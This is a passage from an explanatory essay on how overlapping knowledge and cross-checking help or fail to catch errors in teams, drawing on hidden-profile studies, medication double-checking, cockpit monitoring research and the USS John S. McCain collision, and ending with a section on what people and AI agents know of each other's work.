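A correlation also doesn't establish that knowing more about colleagues' work improves performance. Teams that do well may stay together longer and so get to know each other's work, or capable people may both learn more about their colleagues and perform better. The cross-training experiments are therefore useful, even though they are smaller and their results are less encouraging.

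The positive correlation between overlapping knowledge and performance also doesn't show how much overlap is best. Suppose performance rises as overlap grows from none to a moderate amount, then falls as members spend too much time on each other's jobs. If most of the teams studied had little overlap, the correlation would still be positive, and someone who extrapolated from it would train everyone too much.

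Performance is again the wrong outcome for our purposes. A radar team that identifies 50 aircraft in an hour instead of 40 has improved by a quarter. But if the team has labelled an airliner among those 50 as hostile, its score could still look excellent until someone fires at the airliner.

### The case for specialists

Overlapping knowledge takes up capacity that a team could use to know more. Transactive memory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in the 1980s, avoids this by letting members specialise and ask each other about what they don't know.

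The saving is easy to calculate. In a team of *n* people who can each master *k* procedures, of which *c* are the same for everybody and the rest are different, the team as a whole can master:

*c* + *n*(*k* − *c*)

Four people who can each master 30 procedures cover 120 if there is no overlap. If they all learn the same ten and the rest don't overlap, they cover 90. If they all learn the same 30, they cover 30. Sharing ten procedures means the team covers 30 fewer, but anyone can check those ten. This is a good trade if mistakes in those ten are the most likely to kill someone, and probably a bad one if those ten are the easiest to learn.

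A specialist's knowledge is useless to the team until the specialist mentions it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, more than 80% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers scattered that candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter did, even though each group still had all the facts between them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see which option is best only by combining what they know.

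In an invented example, three officers have to choose between an eastern and a western anchorage. All three know that the eastern one is closer and easier to enter. Only the first officer knows that anchors hold better in the west, only the second knows that the west is sheltered from tonight's wind, and only the third knows that the west has enough water at low tide. Each advantage counts equally.

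| | First officer | Second officer | Third officer | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages of the eastern anchorage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advantages of the western anchorage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each officer arrives at the meeting favouring the east by two to one. If they simply vote, the east wins unanimously, although the west is better by three to two.

Talking should fix this, but it may not. Suppose that each officer has a 40% chance of mentioning any particular fact that he knows. A fact that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A fact that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. For an officer to change his mind, he has to hear both of the facts that he lacks, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Nobody in this example is hiding anything or being stubborn. Common knowledge gets more airtime because more people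 are in a position to bring it up. (Real groups make it worse, since people who already agree with each other have little reason to go on talking.)

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information made better decisions.

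These results favour specialists in so far as discussing shared knowledge leaves less time for the facts that only some members know, which are the reason for having a group. Members whose knowledge overlaps a great deal may talk at length without learning anything from each other. But the most successful groups in these experiments had complete overlap, because every member had read all the facts. This was easy to arrange because the facts fit on a sheet of paper, but it would be impossible with knowledge that takes a career to learn.

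One way to resolve this is to distinguish knowing how to do a job from knowing the facts of a particular case. Hidden-profile experiments divide the facts among team members, whereas cross-training spreads knowledge of the job. An officer who has worked with tide tables can ask whether there is enough water in the eastern anchorage at low tide without having read tonight's table. This overlap leaves the facts with the specialist and gives someone else a reason to ask for them. It seems likely to help with hidden profiles, although Stasser and Titus did not test it. Teams of language models with divided expertise can also fail to pool what they know.

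### Does everyone need the same picture?

The experiments so far have not settled whether team members should understand a situation in the same way or only in ways that fit together. Human-factors researchers have debated this question in their work on situation awareness (SA). Mica Endsley's theory divides SA into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) quotes her definition of shared SA, which is about how far teammates' SA matches where their requirements overlap.

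Endsley asks team members to have the same understanding only of shared requirements, the things they each need to know. A surgeon and an anaesthetist both need to know which leg the operation is on, so they should have the same answer. The surgeon doesn't need to keep track of the patient's breathing as the anaesthetist does, unless something changes that affects the surgery.

The objection from Stanton and colleagues, that people with different purposes need different pictures of the situation, applies even when two people see the same fact. A fall in blood pressure may suggest bleeding to the surgeon, who has to find it, and too high a dose to the anaesthetist. The team is better off having both interpretations.

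The two positions are now close, and the practical disagreement is about how long the list of shared requirements should be and whether similarity is a good measure of success. On the second question, Stanton's side seems to have the stronger case. If the surgeon and the anaesthetist both believe that the operation is on the left leg when it should be on the right, they agree but are both wrong. Sabella's teams provide modest evidence for this view, since the accuracy of their mental models predicted how well they coordinated and the similarity of those models did not.

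But compatibility isn't enough to catch errors either. If the anaesthetist has no idea what the surgeon's next step should look like, nothing the surgeon does will seem to conflict with the anaesthetist's understanding of the operation. This is a reason to want partial overlap in knowledge, whichever side of the argument is right.

Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, shows how difficult the balance can be in practice. She used interviews, training sessions and mission tapes from a European air force unit to study how the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter navigate. Researchers on high-reliability organisations distinguish duplication, where two units perform the same function, from overlap, where they share only some functions. Bakx adds that being able to take over a colleague's task isn't enough, because the outcome may be just as bad if the replacement makes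 the same assumptions.

The pilots have similar training and belong to the same unit, so each can easily step in for the other, but it is harder for either to bring a fresh view. Bakx found that they used their overlap extensively, but that too many connected circumstances affected this overlap for anyone to trust it blindly. This is a case study of one unit, so it can't show how often the overlap prevented harm.

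She also draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that backup can hide failures. If one pilot routinely corrects the other's small navigation mistakes, the flight goes well and the unit may not learn that the second pilot needs more training. The weakness then shows when the first pilot is busy. In a cross-training experiment that records only the team's score, this pair would look successful.

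### How much overlap to aim for

The experiments support some overlap between members whose work depends closely on each other, but not teaching everyone every job. Practising the neighbouring job looks more reliable than being told about it, given the results on rotation and the failure of purely conceptual training. The evidence on depth is too inconsistent to recommend a number of hours, and there may not be a single right number. UC San Diego's *cross training*, an annotated reading list, describes simulations of manufacturing teams by Bokhorst and colleagues (2004) in which the best cross-training policy depended on whether the work ran in series, in parallel or as a job shop. Those simulations looked at how quickly work got through and how evenly it was spread, so the best policy for catching errors might be different.

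To prevent serious errors, a designer would do better to start from the errors than from the jobs, asking which mistakes would cause grave harm and who would see each one in time to stop it. Those people need to know enough of the relevant job to recognise the mistake, but they may need very little of the rest. A plotter, for example, needs to be able to recognise a reversed bearing but not to mend an alidade. None of the cross-training experiments described here used training chosen this way, which may be one reason why their effects on performance are so uneven.

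Experiments of this size would also be unlikely to detect an effect on serious errors, if there was one. Suppose each of 45 teams makes 20 errors during a session, and 2% of errors are serious. Only 18 of the 900 errors would be serious, about nine among the cross-trained teams and nine among the others. If the cross-trained teams caught six of their nine and the other teams caught four, the difference could easily be luck.

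Researchers could get around this by planting the errors. They might give every team one false reading that would wreck the simulated ship, and record whether anyone objects in time. They would also know exactly how many serious errors there were to catch, which no observer on a real bridge can know. But if cross-training raised the chance of catching the planted error from 40% to 60%, a very worthwhile improvement, they would need nearly 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Marks and colleagues had fewer than 50 teams in each experiment. Planting several errors per team would reduce the number of teams needed, but people who have already found two false readings will probably start looking for a third, unlike a crew on an ordinary night.

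## Why informed colleagues still let errors through

Airline pilots and hospital nurses usually know enough about their colleagues' work to recognise a mistake in it, yet they let many mistakes through. Training people in each other's jobs does not help them catch an error that nobody can see. It also does not guarantee that the person assigned to check will actually look, or that someone who notices a problem will get it fixed.

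### When the error is out of sight

Much of the checking in a cockpit depends on overhearing, even though the crew sit within a few feet of each other. In a study from the mid-1990s of how an airline crew passes information around, Hutchins and Tove Klausen described a crew member who confirmed a radio frequency he had overheard. He could do so only because the message had reached him as well as the colleague who needed it. Crews also repeat air traffic control's permissions back over the radio, as Hazlehurst explains, which helps colleagues just as the recorder's repetition of bearings does on a ship.

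The position of the controls matters too. On the Boeing 727, the throttles are between the captain and the first officer, where both can see them. The flight engineer sits behind the first officer and faces a panel on the right-hand side, so the pilots can't see some of what he does. Hutchins and Klausen point out that he makes up for this by telling them what he is doing. *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit and Airbus Flight Control Design*, a discussion thread on a forum for professional mariners, quotes this passage from their study along with a warning about a different control.

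On many airliners, each pilot has a control yoke, and the two yokes are mechanically linked so that they move together. If one pilot pulls back, the other can see and feel it. Other cockpits have unlinked side-sticks on the outer side of each pilot's seat. Hutchins and Klausen accepted that a side-stick might be as good as a yoke, or better, for the pilot using it, but they worried that it changes who has access to what information. With unlinked side-sticks, a pilot who knows the right input may still not know what input a colleague is making.

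People often connect this warning with Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In a 2012 CBS report relayed in the mariners' thread, Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, suggested that the cockpit's design might have been a factor. On this account, the pilot in the left seat believed he had taken control and did not know that his colleague was still holding the other stick back. This fits the warning very well, but an outside pilot's suggestion is much weaker evidence than a finding by the official inquiry would be. It is also unclear how much linked controls would have helped. A pilot who can't see the other side-stick still has instruments that show what the aircraft is doing, so a hidden input makes an error harder to trace but not necessarily impossible to notice.

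Boats can have the same problem. One contributor to the thread was steering a sport-fishing boat from a second helm at the stern, which had no instruments, when somebody at the main helm switched on the autopilot. It overrode his steering, and he nearly ran over a mooring before he realised why. He presumably knew what an autopilot does, but he needed a light on his own panel or a shout from the main helm to know that it was on.

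### Errors at the last step

Medicines in a hospital pass through a chain of people, much as navigational bearings do on a ship. A doctor orders a drug, staff transcribe and verify the order, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) counted the errors at each stage and how many someone stopped.

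The researchers studied 11 units in two Boston hospitals for six months. Trained nurses visited each unit at least daily, asked the staff about errors and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession interviewed the people involved. The researchers counted only errors that injured a patient or could have done so, so their figures are more relevant to serious errors than a count of all errors would be.

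| Stage | Errors | Intercepted | Got through and led to injury | Got through without injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 41 | 26 |
| Transcription and verification | 40 | 13 (33%) | 2 | 25 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 4 | 21 |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) | 40 | 84 |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) | 87 | 156 |

Staff intercepted nearly half of the ordering errors but almost none of the errors in giving the drug. A doctor's mistake normally has to get past a pharmacist and a nurse before it reaches the patient. Nurses made 86% of all the interceptions, but almost nobody could stop the nurses' own errors at the bedside, because those reach the patient at once.

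Wrong doses allow a fairer comparison, because they occurred both when doctors ordered drugs and when nurses gave them. Staff stopped 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, but only two of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug. The more likely explanation is that other staff could catch a doctor's mistake before the drug reached the patient, while no one came after the nurse. A gap in knowledge is unlikely, because nurses would have understood doses as well when giving a drug as when reading an order.

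The 2% figure is probably somewhat too low. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the researchers recorded an error at the ordering, dispensing and administration stages, because staff at each stage could have prevented it. Some of the 126 errors were therefore failures to catch an earlier mistake, and had by definition got through. A nurse who picked up the wrong vial, noticed and put it back may also have left nothing for an investigator to find. Neither problem seems big enough to explain the gap between 2% and 48%.

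The nurses stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients. Leape and colleagues attributed the five failures to missing information about the patient. Nurses who know that a drug is unsafe for allergic patients can use that knowledge only if they also know, at the bedside, that the patient is allergic.

### The second nurse

When nobody checks the last step, the obvious remedy is to add someone who does. Children's hospitals have done this for decades by requiring a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first one gives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, tested how well this works at one such hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses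 had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's medical record to find errors.

The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the doses (1%) got an independent check, in which the second nurse reaches an answer without help from the first. For another 3,296 (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, for example by asking "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" The remaining 231 doses got an incomplete check or none.

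Where the rules required double-checking, doing it made no significant difference to errors or their potential harm. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Because so few of the checks were independent, we can conclude very little about independent checks from this result. It is mainly evidence against the kind of check that nurses did in practice.

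For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and the nurses chose to double-check 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the potential severity was lower too. Perhaps more careful nurses were more likely to ask for a check, in which case the second nurse may have contributed little to the difference. But if nurses asked for help mainly with difficult doses, the true benefit would be larger than it appears. A nurse who asks for a check because something seems odd may also get a better check than one who needs a signature.

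Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, the 3,296 primed checks took about 350 hours of nursing time, with no clear benefit.

One explanation for why informed colleagues still let errors through is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person takes less care because somebody else shares the job. Suppose a nurse working alone misses 10 of every 100 wrong doses. If a second, equally careful nurse checks independently, the two together miss only one. If each relies on the other and misses 30, together they miss nine, which is barely better than one nurse working alone. If each misses 40, together they miss 16, and the patient would be safer with one nurse.

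More generally, if a lone checker misses a fraction *m* of errors, two independent checkers do better only if each misses less than √*m*. If *m* is 10%, each can miss up to about 32%. But this calculation assumes that the second nurse's misses are unrelated to the first's, and a primed check undermines that assumption. Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002), in *Why are four eyes better than two?*, mention that some books on industrial safety call double-checking hazardous, and connect this with social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

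Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and also found more ordinary obstacles: colleagues interrupt the check, no second nurse is free, or the medication room is too crowded. They also cite interviews in which nurses said they skipped checks when they felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. This is a problem for the case for overlapping knowledge, because a nurse who knows a colleague's job well can also see that the colleague is good at it, and may stop checking.

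One alternative is to make checking somebody's main responsibility, as some ships did with the evaluator. A designated checker can't so easily assume that the check is someone else's job. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* reports interviews with 15 designated checkers and 11 other nurses in an emergency department. One checker thought the role should go to someone with more experience, who would know more about medicines and notice more details. The interviews collected opinions about the arrangement and did not measure whether it reduced errors. The evidence for double-checking in general is also thin. An earlier review that Zhao and colleagues cite found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did it.

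### Watching something that is nearly always right

Pilots have a formal duty to check each other. One pilot flies while the other monitors the aircraft, its instruments and the flying pilot's actions. They often swap these roles between flights, so each knows the other's job from experience. If overlapping knowledge were enough, they should catch most of each other's errors.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, found that pilots corrected few of each other's departures from procedure. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and tried to record every deviation, however small. He saw 899, an average of 15 per flight, and people corrected only 18% of them. The other pilot made 63% of those corrections, and the rest came from air traffic controllers, others, or the pilot who had made the mistake.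 The other pilot therefore corrected only about 11% of all the deviations.

The rate varied enormously with the kind of deviation:

| Kind of deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of the panel that directs the autopilot | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Poor coordination between crew and air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
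| Required verification missing | 113 | 1 (1%) |

A skipped verification is hard to notice because the cockpit looks the same whether or not the pilot did it. By contrast, a controller's reply tends to reveal a misunderstanding, and a wrong autopilot setting may soon send the aircraft somewhere unexpected. Skipping a check also does no harm unless there was a problem to find, so nearly every time the crew sees no consequences.

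The 18% figure is not directly comparable with "virtually all" on the ships, partly because an interception rate depends heavily on how many trivial errors the observer counts. Dismukes and Berman report that an earlier study of ordinary flights found crews catching 36% of errors, and a simulator study found 63%. They attribute their own low figure partly to recording very minor deviations, some of which may have been sensible responses to a busy moment. They had only one observer, so nobody could test whether another would have recorded the same deviations.

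A pilot may look directly at a switch and still not notice that it is in the wrong position. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". After finding the switch in the correct position on hundreds of flights, the pilot expects to find it there again, and a quick glance may only confirm that expectation. In 43 cases, Berman saw a pilot give the checklist response without first looking at the item, or say that an item was correctly set when it wasn't.

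A second or third look at a switch may add very little if a pilot expects it to be right, and missing an error this way can be fatal. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation on manual instead of automatic, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. Both pilots' procedures told them to check the switch, but they missed the setting in their preflight procedure, in the checklist before starting the engines, and in the checklist after take-off. When the pressure warning sounded, they apparently mistook it for a different alarm and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died.

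Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators had blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist. Serious errors do get past checklists, though accident records alone can't show how often.

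### Noticing without correcting

Berman's observations also suggest that rank matters. First officers pointed out 12.1% of the captain's deviations when the captain was flying, while captains corrected 27.9% of the first officer's when the roles were reversed. Unfamiliarity with the job is a weaker explanation for missed errors here than it was on the ships. Junior sailors had never done their superiors' jobs, whereas first officers fly the same aircraft as captains and follow the same procedures.

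The data do not show whether the first officers noticed less or said less. If they noticed as much as the captains did, and the captains mentioned everything they noticed, then the first officers failed to mention 57% of what they saw (1 − 12.1/27.9). At the other extreme, they might have mentioned everything but noticed less than half as much as the captains, perhaps because captains have more experience. The explanation is probably a mix of the two. More training in the captain's job would help first officers notice more, but it might not make them more willing to speak up.

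Staying silent about a particular error is often reasonable. Dismukes and Berman point out that a first officer has to consider whether mentioning one harmless deviation after another will make the cockpit tense. Captains also hold back, because first officers may stop talking openly to a captain who corrects everything. Timing makes some errors awkward to challenge. The monitoring pilot has to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before a chime sounds, so the flying pilot doesn't know the call is late until the chime has made it unnecessary. But pilots can't always tell at the time which deviations will matter.

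Similarly, Zhao and colleagues list junior nurses' reluctance to question a senior colleague's preparation among the possible reasons why double-checks fail. When a hospital pairs a new nurse with an experienced one, the new nurse may sign the check but defer to the experienced nurse's judgment.

Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to fixing it, either. Hazlehurst retells a case from a 1984 paper by Lauber about a crew in a flight simulator. The captain and first officer had decided to dump fuel to reach a landing weight of 570,000 pounds. The flight engineer calculated that this would take four and a half minutes. It needed about 12, but the captain accepted the engineer's figure without comment, and the engineer stopped after three. If 12 minutes was right, he had dumped only about a quarter of the excess.

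Over the following minutes, the crew had several chances to recover. The engineer was unsatisfied and began to recalculate, but a hydraulic failure interrupted him. He later noticed that the aircraft was much too heavy, but further interruptions kept him from dealing further with the fuel. The captain then saw that the weight indicator read 647,000 pounds and decided to land overweight. Finally, the engineer spent a minute and a half rechecking his calculations and announced that the indicator must be wrong, and the crew landed 77,000 pounds too heavy.

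The error first got through because the captain said nothing, but two people later saw clear evidence of it. One accepted the consequences, and the other explained the evidence away. More knowledge might have helped the captain reject the figure of four and a half minutes, since a rough idea of how fast fuel leaves the tanks would have been enough. Once the crew were dealing with a failed hydraulic system, they mainly needed someone with time to finish the calculation.

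Airlines use crew resource management to train crews to share information and to encourage junior members to challenge senior ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration also published guidance on monitoring in 2003, and many airlines renamed the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot". Berman observed crews between 2005 and 2008, after these changes had begun, and Dismukes and Berman concluded that the industry's efforts to help pilots catch errors appeared to be falling short. But they had no untrained crews for comparison, and without the training, first officers might have challenged even fewer of their captains' deviations than the 12.1% they did challenge.

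Dismukes and Berman suggest making it easier for pilots to challenge each other. Airlines could require the monitoring pilot to call out the size of a problem, such as "20 knots fast". A busy colleague then knows what to fix, and a first officer may find it easier to read out a number than to tell the captain that he is flying badly. Berman heard no callouts of this kind when an approach was going wrong, though the airlines did not require them.

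Some first officers found their own ways to correct an omission without accusing anyone. One captain skipped the briefing before departure and, when the checklist reached that item, only asked whether there were any questions. The first officer said he would like a briefing and then gave it himself, and the captain added some relevant information.

### Which errors get through

Colleagues catch some kinds of errors more reliably than others. Nihei and colleagues found a clear example in proofreading when they asked 16 students working alone and 16 pairs to find 20 misprints in two Japanese texts. Ten were surface errors, such as missing or swapped characters, which a reader can spot by looking at one word. The other ten were contextual errors, such as "nurse" in place of "doctor" or "did not go" in place of "went", which require following the meaning. Each pair shared one booklet and discussed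 what they found.

| | Found by one reader | Most that two separate readers should find | Found by a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors (of 10) | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Contextual errors (of 10) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

The middle column is a calculation of what two people would find if they read separately, missed errors independently of each other, and pooled their results. If one reader finds a fraction *p* of the errors, two will find 1 − (1 − *p*)². This is the most to expect on average, because both readers will tend to miss the harder misprints.

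The pairs more than doubled the number of surface errors found, which was better than expected from two people reading separately. Their gain on contextual errors was so small that it could easily be chance, even though they spent 52% longer on the task. Nihei and colleagues think that discussion freed the pairs from reading for meaning, a habit that lets readers mentally correct a misspelled word without noticing it. That would explain the gain on surface errors, but it also suggests that looking for wrong characters may take time away from checking whether the sentence makes sense.

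A contextual error isn't necessarily serious, and misprints in an essay don't hurt anyone, but an error can be both contextual and serious. A nurse will probably question an order if the doctor has misspelled the drug's name. But if the doctor correctly spells the name of the wrong drug, the order looks normal, and only someone who thinks about what is wrong with the patient will object.

The hospital data fit this pattern. Staff intercepted 70% of the wrong doses that doctors ordered, but only 28 of the other 80 ordering errors (35%). A nurse can compare a dose with the usual range, but may need to know why the doctor chose a drug to judge whether it was the right choice. Uncaught ordering errors also led to injury most often, in 41 of 67 cases (61%), compared with 40 of the 124 uncaught errors in giving the drug (32%) and two of the 27 in transcription (7%).

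The 61% has at least two possible explanations. Staff may tend to stop the obvious ordering errors and miss the dangerous ones, or investigators may have found uncaught ordering errors more easily when the patient had been hurt, which would inflate the figure. Leape and colleagues would have had to grade the potential harm of the intercepted errors as well to tell these apart. Westbrook and colleagues did grade errors by potential severity, and found that errors were less severe where nurses had chosen to double-check. However, their figures describe the errors that remained after checking, so they do not show how many serious errors the second nurse stopped.

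The evidence from cockpit observations is mixed. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence, while 8.5% put the aircraft into a state the crew then had to correct. Crews caught most wrong autopilot settings and about half of the wrongly configured systems, both of which can be dangerous. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots may be more likely to challenge a deviation if it is easy to observe or likely to cause problems. If so, an average over all deviations understates how well crews deal with those likely to cause problems.

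Unstabilised approaches are the worrying exception. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a certain height. If it is still unstabilised at the final gate, 500 or 1,000 feet up depending on the airline, the crew must abandon the landing and go around. Eleven of the 60 flights had an unstabilised approach, and nine were still unstabilised at the final gate. One of those nine crews went around, and the other eight landed.

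All eight approaches stabilised before touchdown, at heights between 900 and 200 feet, so the pilots could argue that they had judged correctly. But the airlines had the rule so that nobody would have to judge this so close to the ground. Monitoring pilots often omitted the required callout, and Dismukes and Berman note that the same omission has contributed to several landing accidents. These pilots surely knew what a stabilised approach looks like. They may have assumed that the flying pilot already knew about the problem, or been reluctant to distract somebody who was struggling. Both reasons are strongest when the flying pilot is overloaded and most needs the callout.

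Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals concentrate independent double-checks on higher-risk situations. This seems better than spending hundreds of hours on primed checks of everything, and nurses would probably take a rare check more seriously than a routine one. But hospitals must know in advance where the risk is, and a list of dangerous drugs would not help a patient who is allergic to an ordinary antibiotic.

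## What people and AI systems know of each other's work

Two airline pilots can check each other because each has done the other's job. But a person and an AI system that work together usually have quite different knowledge. A large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text, has textbook knowledge of many jobs but often lacks the facts of a particular workplace. The person working with it knows the workplace, but has seldom done the model's job and can't easily work out how it made an error.

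Suppose a language model plans a ship's route into harbour. It has the collision rules and can calculate the height of the tide. But it may have no information that the ship's depth sounder has read half a metre too deep since a repair last month, because two officers discussed the fault and nobody wrote it down. The navigator who reviews the plan knows about the fault, and she can see on the chart if the route crosses a sandbank. But she can't tell whether the model used an old chart, misread a number or ignored an instruction, so she can reject the route but has little idea which other parts of the plan to distrust.

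A plotter on one of Hutchins's ships had at least taken bearings himself, but no navigator started out as a language model.

### What the model lacks about the workplace

There is good evidence that language models have broad knowledge. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) already described models that could do a wide range of tasks with little or no extra training, and models have improved a great deal since. It is less clear whether they still lack local facts, because people can now connect a model to a team's files and let it read them all.

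For *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed four members of a scientific team that works with biological data, interviewed seven members of a machine-learning team, and examined their own group's work at Microsoft Research. At least some members of each group used AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

The scientific team kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store that both people and agents could read. This helped the agents find connections between studies, but they did not reliably bring up earlier work when it became relevant. Some of what the team knew was also never recorded there. Members would gather round one session, argue about what to ask the agent, and settle on an answer, so the agent could end up with their conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

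Lindley's group kept extensive records, including transcripts of 186 meetings, but still found it hard to tell what an agent was taking into account. The group often left its written goals unchanged as the work changed, and the agents consulted those goals first. Outdated information may be more dangerous than missing information, because an agent with no data on the depth sounder might ask for some or add a safety margin, while one with last year's calibration record has no reason to do either.

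Giving an agent more to read doesn't necessarily help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run but did not generally make them more successful. They also cite Shaikh and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models did less than people to establish common ground in a conversation, for example by asking for clarification. Those models are now old, so the difference may be smaller today.

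This is fairly good evidence that agents miss local facts, but it doesn't measure how often a missing fact causes an error. The three cases are small, and in one of them the researchers studied themselves. Human teams lose track of things too. Members of the machine-learning team sometimes thought they all had the same objective when they understood it differently. But a member who missed a meeting could often catch up by talking to someone who had been there, and much of what people learn this way is never written down for an agent to read.

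### What people don't know about the model

In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that people differ more from AI systems than from each other, and in ways that are harder to interpret. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop of 70 researchers in September 2025. It cites earlier studies in which users formed incomplete or mistaken ideas of how a system behaved, and took a fluent answer or a confidence score as evidence that the answer was right. Explanations of the output did not reliably help users tell when the system would fail.

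On their account, people struggle to make sense of an AI system's mistakes partly because it has no reputation or recognised role. If a newly qualified nurse gets a dose wrong, her colleagues know roughly what she has studied and which calculations students find difficult. People have no comparable experience to draw on when a language model solves a hard problem and then makes an elementary mistake.

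The amount of work that agents produce makes this worse. Members of the machine-learning team told Lindley and colleagues that agents increased the team's output and so widened the gap between what it had produced and what any one person understood. In the scientific team, the next person to use agent-written code and analyses could often see what the agent had done but not why. A human colleague's code can also leave out the reasons, but the colleague can usually explain them.

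Chen and colleagues made no new measurements, and some of the studies they rely on tested systems that are now obsolete. Even so, people's difficulty in understanding the model seems likely to last longer than the model's lack of local knowledge. A team can supply local facts if it records them and keeps them current, but people can't learn how a language model works by taking its place. They can, however, test the model on 1,000 cases whose answers they already know, which would be rude and impractical with a colleague. This could show them where the model goes wrong, even if they never learn why. They would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model.

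### The steering console on USS John S. McCain

A crew can get into serious trouble if it doesn't understand a machine, even one much simpler than a language model. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

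Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau also investigated, and its *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) explains the controls. Sailors could steer the destroyer from five stations, including the helm on the bridge, the lee helm next to it, and aft steering, which was mainly for emergencies. Less than an hour before the collision, the captain had ordered the steering into "backup manual" mode, in which any station could take control without permission from the station that had it.

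The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* recounts that at 0519 the commanding officer of the John S McCain noticed the helmsman struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles. The helmsman should have kept the steering, but it moved to the lee helm as well. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course, and when the steering moved, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman found that he couldn't steer and reported a loss of steering.

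The steering worked the whole time, and the sailor sitting next to him had control of it. Over the next three minutes, the crew made several more mistakes with the controls.

| Time | What happened | What somebody needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| 0436 | The captain ordered backup manual mode | Another station could now take the steering without the helmsman's agreement |
| Just before 0521 | The steering moved to the lee helm | How to transfer the throttles alone |
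| About 0521 | The helmsman reported a loss of steering | Where the steering had gone, or how to take it back |
| About 0522 | The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller | A transfer uncouples the two throttles |
| About 0523 | Aft steering took over with the rudder hard left | The rudder's position before taking control |

The best chance to break this chain came at 0521. The tanker was less than 0.3 nautical miles away, a distance the destroyer covered in about a minute, but the two ships were still on nearly parallel courses. The console had an emergency override button, which the crew could have used without working out where control of the steering had gone. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reproduces the board's conclusion that pressing the button at this point would have restored control of the steering and probably avoided the collision.

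The ship's emergency procedure began with that button. Paradies (2019), in a blog post about the accident, explains why the crew didn't press it. The helmsman and the other enlisted sailors on watch thought it would send the steering to the aft station, because they had learned that in training. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, thought it would only put the steering into manual mode. She believed the steering was already in that mode, so she moved on to the next step. She was right about the helm but not the lee helm. She could have corrected the helmsman's mistake if she had not made a different one about the same button.

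More overlap between the two sailors' jobs would probably not have helped. The helmsman already knew how to do the lee helmsman's new job, because he had been working the throttles himself a minute or two earlier. But he didn't know how the console divided the two jobs between them. Ordinary cross-training could easily leave this out, since each sailor might learn to steer and to control the speed without learning what happens when one task moves to another station.

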